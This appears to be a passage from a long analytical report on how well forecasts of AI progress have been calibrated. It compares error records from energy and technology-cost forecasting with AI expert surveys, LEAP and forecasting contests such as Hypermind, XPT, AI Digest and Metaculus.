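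Bell curves may still understate the largest errors. Kaack and colleagues say extreme errors are frequent in energy forecasting, citing 1994 work by Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues that built distributions from the agency's past errors. Suppose that 80% of errors are smaller than 10 units. Under a bell curve, an error above 30 units happens about once in 8,300 forecasts. Under a double exponential distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme errors more likely, it happens once in 125. The 2017 test had at most 11 outlooks for each quantity and lead time, so it provides little evidence about which distribution is closer to the truth. The difference is small for an 80% interval, but the bell curve is not reliable for 99% coverage.

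### Population variants

Statistical offices often publish high, medium and low variants of their population projections. *Dimensions of global population projections* describes the high and low variants as meant to cover a "plausible range", without giving that range a probability. An analyst can count how many outcomes fall between the two variants, but can't judge whether 70% would be a good result without a stated probability to compare it with.

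Variants can also be much too wide. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?* compares Norway's official variants with a simulation that lets births, deaths and migration vary from year to year. For 2060, the simulation's 80% interval was 5.50 to 6.77 million people, while the official variants ran from 5.18 to 7.09 million, a range 50% wider. The high variant assumes high fertility, long lives and high migration in every future year, but birth rates may be high one year and low the next, so some of the errors cancel. The energy scenarios were too narrow because they changed too few assumptions together. In both fields, the width of the range depends on which errors are assumed to occur together, and readers who see only the final range can't judge that assumption.

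### Technology costs

Technology costs are the closest parallel to AI trends because many of them fall exponentially. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a general form of Moore's law, which assumes that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each technology, they chose past dates, estimated the trend from the few years before each date, and forecast the costs that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

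Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. In the straight-line formula from the section on setting intervals, a bad year has no effect on later ones. Here its effect is permanent, so errors accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes, τ the lead time in years and *K* the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes, then

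average squared error / *K*² = [(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)] × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated trend and is the larger of the two once the lead time exceeds *m* years. The first factor accounts for the uncertainty in estimating *K* from few data points. The table shows the resulting typical error as a multiple of *K*.

| Lead time | 5 past changes | 16 past changes |
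|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The formula has the right shape, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The reason is that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ, the share of each year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. If σ² is the variance of the shocks, the formula becomes

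average squared error = σ² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (τ + τ²/*m*)]

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the real ones at nearly all lead times, and so did the shape of their distribution. Part of this agreement is by design, because θ was chosen to match the errors, but it is still impressive that one value fits 20 lead times. Averaging direct estimates of θ from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which would have made the intervals too narrow.

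For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, they forecast that the price would fall about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their parameters imply a median of about $0.15 for 2030 and an 80% interval from $0.04 to $0.56. The interval extends a factor of nearly four on either side of the median, even though the forecast used 33 years of data on a fairly steady trend.

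Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using the full record, so they dropped those that turned out not to improve, such as nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have made that selection, so someone extrapolating promising trends then would probably have made larger errors than Farmer and Lafond found.

They also found that faster progress is less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (both in natural logarithms). DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about every ten months. METR's time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast as sequencing costs halved, so nobody can safely extend the relationship to AI. Still, the relationship gives no reason to expect unusually narrow intervals for AI forecasts.

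Another model, Wright's law, predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. *The structure of technological learning* reports that alternative learning models give materially different cost projections for hydrogen equipment, even with the same assumed learning rate.

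Meng and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds of model with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They generated forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years, up to ten years ahead, and checked them against costs in 2019. The models' 90% intervals contained the observed costs much more often than the experts' did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, one of the research centres involved. The models' medians were also closer to the observed costs for five of the six technologies.

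Experts and models nevertheless both underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The errors would then share a cause, and with six related technologies and one outcome year, the study is close to a single test. Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency in the other direction, with progress slower than forecast at lead times above 11 years. Exponential extrapolation therefore has no fixed bias that a forecaster could correct.

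Expert forecasts can change a great deal in a few years. Berkeley Lab reports that wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be half of what experts had predicted in the 2015 survey. Experts may do better when asked about something they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, and the analyst uses data on similar technologies to turn those ratings into a cost forecast. For onshore wind and two solar technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

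### Applying these records to AI

Many AI measures grow exponentially, so even without a long AI record, a forecaster can use the pattern by which forecast errors grew with lead time for other technologies. Suppose a forecaster estimates a trend from five yearly changes and has measured errors one year ahead on a logarithmic scale. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula with θ = 0.63, the interval should be about 1.8 times as wide at two years as at one, and 2.5 times as wide at three. This assumes that shocks to AI progress persist as they did for other technologies, but it is a better starting point than using the same width for every year.

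Definitions of economic measures also change after forecasts are made. Before 1999, forecasters predicted a measure of US economic output that excluded investment in software. Reifschneider and Tulip adjusted the later figures so that changes in definition would not count as forecasting errors. AI researchers could do the same when Epoch AI refits its index or METR changes its tasks. But a government that ties a rule to the published number also has to plan for revisions, so it needs an error record that includes them.

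The largest difference between these error records and those for AI is their length. The Fed's 20 years of errors still leave its coverage uncertain, and few AI measures have existed for even five years. Farmer and Lafond made up for short records by pooling many technologies, which worked because chemicals and transistors don't usually have the same good and bad years. Pooling AI benchmarks is less effective because their errors are shared.

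Benchmarks also saturate, whereas a cost can keep halving. Interest rates are a closer comparison, because they can't fall far below zero. Reifschneider and Tulip warn that the distribution of possible rates becomes lopsided near that limit. A benchmark score of 95% likewise has little room to rise, so an interval based on errors from years when scores were around 50% would extend past 100%.

Finally, people's responses to outcomes can affect how quickly forecast errors grow. In the Fed's table, inflation errors are only slightly larger at three years than at one, presumably because the central bank acts to bring inflation back to its target. Nothing comparable brings AI progress back toward its forecast. A surprisingly good result can attract more money and researchers, which would push later results further above the forecast. Disappointing results could reduce both, so errors in either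 direction might grow faster than they do for inflation.

The energy record suggests that adjusting new forecasts by the average past error often makes them worse, so raising AI forecasts to correct for past underestimates of progress could make them less accurate. A more cautious option is to keep the central forecast and base the interval's width on a measure of past errors that includes their bias, such as the root mean square error (RMSE). The interval then allows for another underestimate without assuming that one will happen.

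## Surveys of AI experts compared with outcomes

Most of the evidence on how far experts have underestimated AI progress comes from two survey projects. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends the same panel new questions about once a month. Both projects ask respondents for more than a single best guess, so analysts can turn the answers into distributions.

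### From answers to distributions

AI Impacts received 352 responses to its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For each milestone, respondents give several points on a curve of probability over time. Some, chosen at random, say in how many years the chance of reaching the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The others are given numbers of years, such as 10 or 20, and say how likely the milestone is within each period.

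The analysts still fit a gamma curve to each person's points and average the probabilities, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. Both steps require judgement, according to Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). For instance, if someone's earliest point is a 10% chance in ten years, the probability for the next two years comes mostly from the shape of the gamma curve.

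In the 2016 round, experts forecast slower progress when asked for the probability of human-level AI by a given date than when asked for the date at which it would reach a given probability. The two questions should produce the same curve, but people asked for the date with a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Governments usually ask for probabilities, such as how likely a capability is by 2030, so they will tend to get slower forecasts than if they had asked for dates. Averaging the two groups' answers gives a forecast between them, but nobody knows which format is better calibrated.

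The definition of the milestone can matter even more. In the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, even though AI Impacts had asked mostly identical questions only 14 months before. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, which may explain part of the shift.

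Some of these forecasts will not resolve for generations. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answers for full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, which gives an 80% interval from 2066 to 2216.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations. The questions, which superforecasters and members of the public also answer, are mostly about nearer dates. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each person gives the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the outer two form a 50% interval.

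The headline figure is usually the median of the experts' medians. The bands on many of the charts show how much those medians differ, but a reader could easily mistake the bands for prediction intervals. For some questions, Murphy and colleagues also publish pooled distributions, which combine each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts.

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panelists reach this agreement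 before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Those dates don't account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is closer to 2057 than 2050. This is approximate because the medians of the two questions may come from different people. Forecasts on the prediction sites that AI Digest tracks gave a 55% chance of AGI before 2030, but they used different definitions and came from a different group of people.

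### Forecasts and outcomes

The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, according to Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

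A median alone doesn't show whether this outcome was outside the researchers' intervals. If they thought an unsolved problem had the same chance of being solved each year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, so the outcome would be just outside a 90% interval. Researchers who expected AI to improve steadily would have given a solution in the early years an even lower chance.

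LEAP asked a similar but more forgiving question. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, this forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 81% (a score of 0.04 or better), and another quarter gave 30% or less (0.49 or worse). But a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline doesn't measure how early the event happens, and this one came 14 years before the deadline. Someone who used the 60% forecast to plan for 2027 would have been almost as badly prepared as someone who used the 2054 date.

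The table compares other LEAP medians with what had happened by the time of the reviews.

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2030 | 33% | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

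The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and models passed 90% about four years before then. The public's median forecast was 50%.

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader noted in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such problems would be roughly 12% to 62%. The four leading models before it had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different problems.

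The question also resolves on the highest score reached, even if later problem sets turn out to be harder, so forecasters should have allowed for one lucky result raising the maximum. Still, Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. Small samples alone probably don't explain so large a gap from a median of 14%.

The time-horizon forecasts came much closer to being overtaken while the survey was still open. When it opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

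Extrapolating from METR's January doubling time of 131 days for the 50% time horizon would have been more accurate than the median expert forecast. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling every 216 days, so experts were in effect forecasting a slowdown. METR's measurements are noisy, and one jump doesn't establish a new trend, but the median forecasts implied very little growth after May.

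The same experts forecast an even sharper slowdown later. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Under the two medians, the time horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then only slightly more than double over the next three or four years. Some experts may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of computing power. They may also have answered each question separately without comparing the growth rates.

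In a separate project on biological risks from AI, the institute asked specialists when AI systems would reach a particular level of expert skill. They typically expected this to take years, but tests showed that a model had already reached it. Extending their intervals further into the future would not have helped, because an interval that starts today can't contain a date in the past. A government that wants such a forecast should first have someone test the newest models.

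Economic forecasts have been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The panel's view of AI's long-term importance has barely changed. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Benchmark surprises therefore needn't change a forecast of social effects by much, and the panel's underestimates of benchmark progress are poor evidence about those effects.

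### Coverage of the experts' intervals

All these comparisons use medians. The institute collects the quantiles needed to calculate coverage, but no coverage figures for LEAP's 50% intervals appear to be public.

The panel's disagreement limits how good that coverage can be. Murphy and colleagues find that the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. Suppose every expert gives a bell curve of the same width, and the centres of these curves also follow a bell curve. Even if the average of the centres always equalled the outcome, just under half of the experts' 50% intervals would contain it. Any error in the average would lower that share, to about 30% if outcomes varied as much as the pooled distribution implies.

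Real forecasts are messier than this, and the 49% is an average over many questions. But the panel's central forecasts on benchmarks have been far from exact, so the typical expert's intervals for benchmarks are very probably too narrow. The pooled distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's, so a planner should prefer it to any one panelist's range. It could still be badly wrong when the whole panel errs in the same direction, as it did on FrontierMath.

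Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published a review of his own forecasts. He reports that three of five outcomes fell within his intervals and that his other two forecasts were much too slow.

| Question | Todd's median | Outcome by his review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | on track |
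| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | not given | 5.7%, inside his interval |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | perhaps lower, but inside his interval |

If these are the 50% intervals that LEAP normally collects, three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster should get. Even with 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The count is also provisional, because Todd wrote in October and two of his three successes depend on year-end figures.

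He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points. On the steady logarithmic trend he describes, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly. Other panelists may have made the same mistake with LiveCodeBench Pro, whose best scores were still low when they made their forecasts.

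Todd also ranks the groups, finding that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says that what leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. This is a rough interval based on past errors, but he chose it after seeing the results and does not say how many promises it fits.

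Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts in the LEAP data. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, reports no statistically significant difference between the two groups in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. But they expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions from that earlier contest.

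Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because they rarely include probabilities or criteria for judging whether they came true. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Two people could agree on what AI could do at the end of 2027 and still disagree about whether this prediction had come true.

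### Who answers, and how carefully

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that people who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 5%.

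That defence mostly concerns the questions about risk. For dates, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If so, the missing researchers would have expected slower progress, and including them would have made the forecast for mathematics even less accurate. There is some evidence of the opposite bias, since people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner but were only 84% as likely as average to respond. This difference in response rates seems too small to explain an error of 28 years.

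Haste is a more serious problem. AI Impacts' respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls the 2023 results full of contradictions, and Grace herself describes experts' predictions as "inconsistent and unreliable". She argues that they are still worth having, because policymakers will otherwise act on guesses that nobody has written down. More time may make answers more consistent, but LEAP panelists, who spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write explanations, also underestimated the benchmark results.

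Some milestones are so vague that it can be unclear whether they have been met. "Substantially assist" in solving a mathematical problem could mean anything from checking a calculation to supplying the main idea. LEAP's panel will resolve its AGI question by vote, so each forecaster has to predict both how the technology will develop and how several hundred other panelists will judge it.

The same design led to a mistake in the institute's summary. LEAP had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world was closest to a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Both the launch post and Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the post on November 25, 2025. The two readings can differ a lot. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid,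 would answer 25% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The 23% figure therefore can't be used in a risk calculation as the probability of rapid progress.

### Early reviews and surprising questions

Reviewers tend to write about the questions that produced surprises. The institute's post on its fourth survey opened with the benchmark on which progress had outpaced the panel's forecasts. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the post on another survey left out nuance from the full report. A reader who sees only the highlights can't calculate a miss rate, because nobody has listed the questions whose outcomes matched the forecasts.

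Checking forecasts early also biases the results, because underestimates of progress can be found sooner than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast for the end of 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but cannot prove too high until 2030 is over. Similarly, a solution published in 2026 would immediately show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but if the solution came in 2080, the error would not show until after 2054. If a panel makes 100 forecasts for 2030, half of them too high and half too low, a review in 2026 could find a dozen errors, all of them underestimates.

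This means that nobody can estimate the panel's average bias from the misses on FrontierMath and the mathematical problem, though it doesn't explain those misses, which were far too large to be ordinary scatter. The errors are also related, since better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming over the same 18 months. If each separate period counts as one test, the surveys have so far provided little more than one.

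A fair score would cover every survey question whose deadline had passed, including those with unsurprising outcomes. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. After that year ends, an analyst could compare the number of milestones on the whole list that arrived with the number respondents expected. LEAP's questions for the end of 2026 will allow a similar check within weeks. Because those forecasts include quartiles, the institute could publish coverage as well as errors in the medians.

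## Forecasting contests and prediction platforms on AI questions

LEAP's experts can't be fairly tested for another few weeks, but several AI forecasting contests have already reached their deadlines. Organisers write the questions in advance and normally score every question that resolves, so the results include the unsurprising outcomes that reviews of expert surveys tend to leave out.

### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

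In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants forecast the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level; a test of video recognition; and a test of recognizing images altered to fool the system. Participants gave full probability distributions nine to eleven months before the first deadline. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared these forecasts with the results.

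| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the forecast, inside the interval |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below the forecast, inside the interval |

If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more of four 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The two misses probably share a cause, since better language models score higher on both tests. But the MATH miss was very large, as models reached the crowd's 2025 forecast of just over 50% three years early.

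The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the question resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so if Minerva's results had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate. Someone who expects a jump but doesn't know its date needs a distribution with two peaks, one near the current score and one far above it. Hypermind's software didn't allow that, and on some questions it also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He doubted that better software would have prevented his miss on MATH.

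Low prizes might also explain the crowd's poor forecast, because the average payout was only about $20 per question. However, Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software that allowed any distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. One reader pointed out, with hindsight, a precedent for such a jump on Lambada, an older language benchmark, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. An interval based on how other benchmarks moved in their first year would have been much wider than the crowd's.

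Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the next round, in July 2022. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters made similar predictions and did slightly better. The MATH result was within the range forecast by Hypermind's crowd, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution. The crowd's median for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. He considers his own forecasts and those of Metaculus well calibrated, but acknowledges that this judgment rests on only two outcomes.

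One participant commented that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outside forecasters were therefore partly guessing at a number that already existed, which a government could perhaps have learned by asking GPT-4's developer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from these two rounds that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence for that is weak, because the 2021 expert views came from informal conversations, as Steinhardt explains, whereas the 2022 views were written forecasts with some money at stake. The apparent improvement may only reflect people taking more care when they know their forecasts will be scored.

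### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, with lead times of up to about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for the outcomes of four AI questions:

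| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute describes the benchmark figures as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". Any exact score would have almost no probability, so the figures are presumably the chances of scoring at least as high as the score achieved. The Olympiad figure is presumably the chance of a gold medal by that date. The averages are simple means of the four probabilities, and the chance of all four outcomes occurring would be lower.

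On that reading, the table also shows coverage. An outcome fell outside a group's 80% interval if the group had given less than a 10% chance to progress at least that fast. The experts' 80% intervals contained three of the four outcomes, and the superforecasters' contained one. The experts' 90% intervals contained all four, and the superforecasters' contained three. These figures are respectable for 90% intervals, so the main fault was in the medians, which were all too low. For a calibrated group, the probabilities in the table would average about 50% over many questions.

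Some superforecasters seem to have started from an outdated score. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. One forecaster cited the overly low forecasts in Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again.

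Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that extrapolation beats people on AI questions in particular.

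Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI record may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

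The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100. It had hoped that accuracy would help identify whose views on long-term risks to trust. A government therefore can't settle a dispute about extinction risk by checking who forecast the benchmarks more accurately. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

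### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress during 2025, with outcomes judged at the end of the year. The questions covered five benchmarks related to AI research, plus revenue and public concern. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, counts 421 participants. They came mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

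| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
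| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and untested newer models might have scored higher.

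The 20-point miss on Cybench probably had two causes, judging by the reasons a few dozen participants gave. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified the crowd was too optimistic, partly because people expected a benchmark with scores already above 70% to saturate quickly. The error for OSWorld doubled after the analysis came out, when Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

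The crowd forecast only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' combined annualised revenue was closer to $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigns to its models. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people with little training. The median forecasts were better for cybersecurity (60%) and model autonomy (65%), where the levels also rose. Three questions are too few to show much about accuracy, but the average Brier score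 across them is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Governments that tie a forecast to a company's own definitions face the same problem, because the company can change them before the forecast resolves.

The published crowd forecast for each numerical question is the median of the participants' medians, so the results can't be used to assess coverage. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 16th and 41st overall. Both scored worst on RE-Bench because they forecast too much progress.

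The 2026 round closed on January 25. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work, and they resolve at the end of the year. A good result in one year may not carry over to the next. Ajeya Cotra finished third for 2025, but she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative.

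### The Metaculus record

Metaculus has more resolved AI questions than any of these contests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned an AI Progress tournament there in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published calculated where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution, and reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress. Pooled together, the outcomes showed no sign of bias in either direction. The picture changed when the analysis separated the questions by subject:

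| Subject | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

Some of these overestimates have little to do with AI capabilities. The computing questions included the total performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Six-month paper counts depend heavily on conference deadlines.

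The intervals also look too narrow. When the crowd overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10% quantile than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. For a calibrated crowd, it would be only a quarter as likely. If about half of all outcomes fell below the median, then more than a quarter fell below the 10% quantile, instead of a tenth. The test of the pooled results could easily miss an error this large. It measures the largest gap between the expected and observed shares. With 69 questions, that gap must be about 16 percentage points for the test to detect miscalibration, and this one may be only slightly more than 15.

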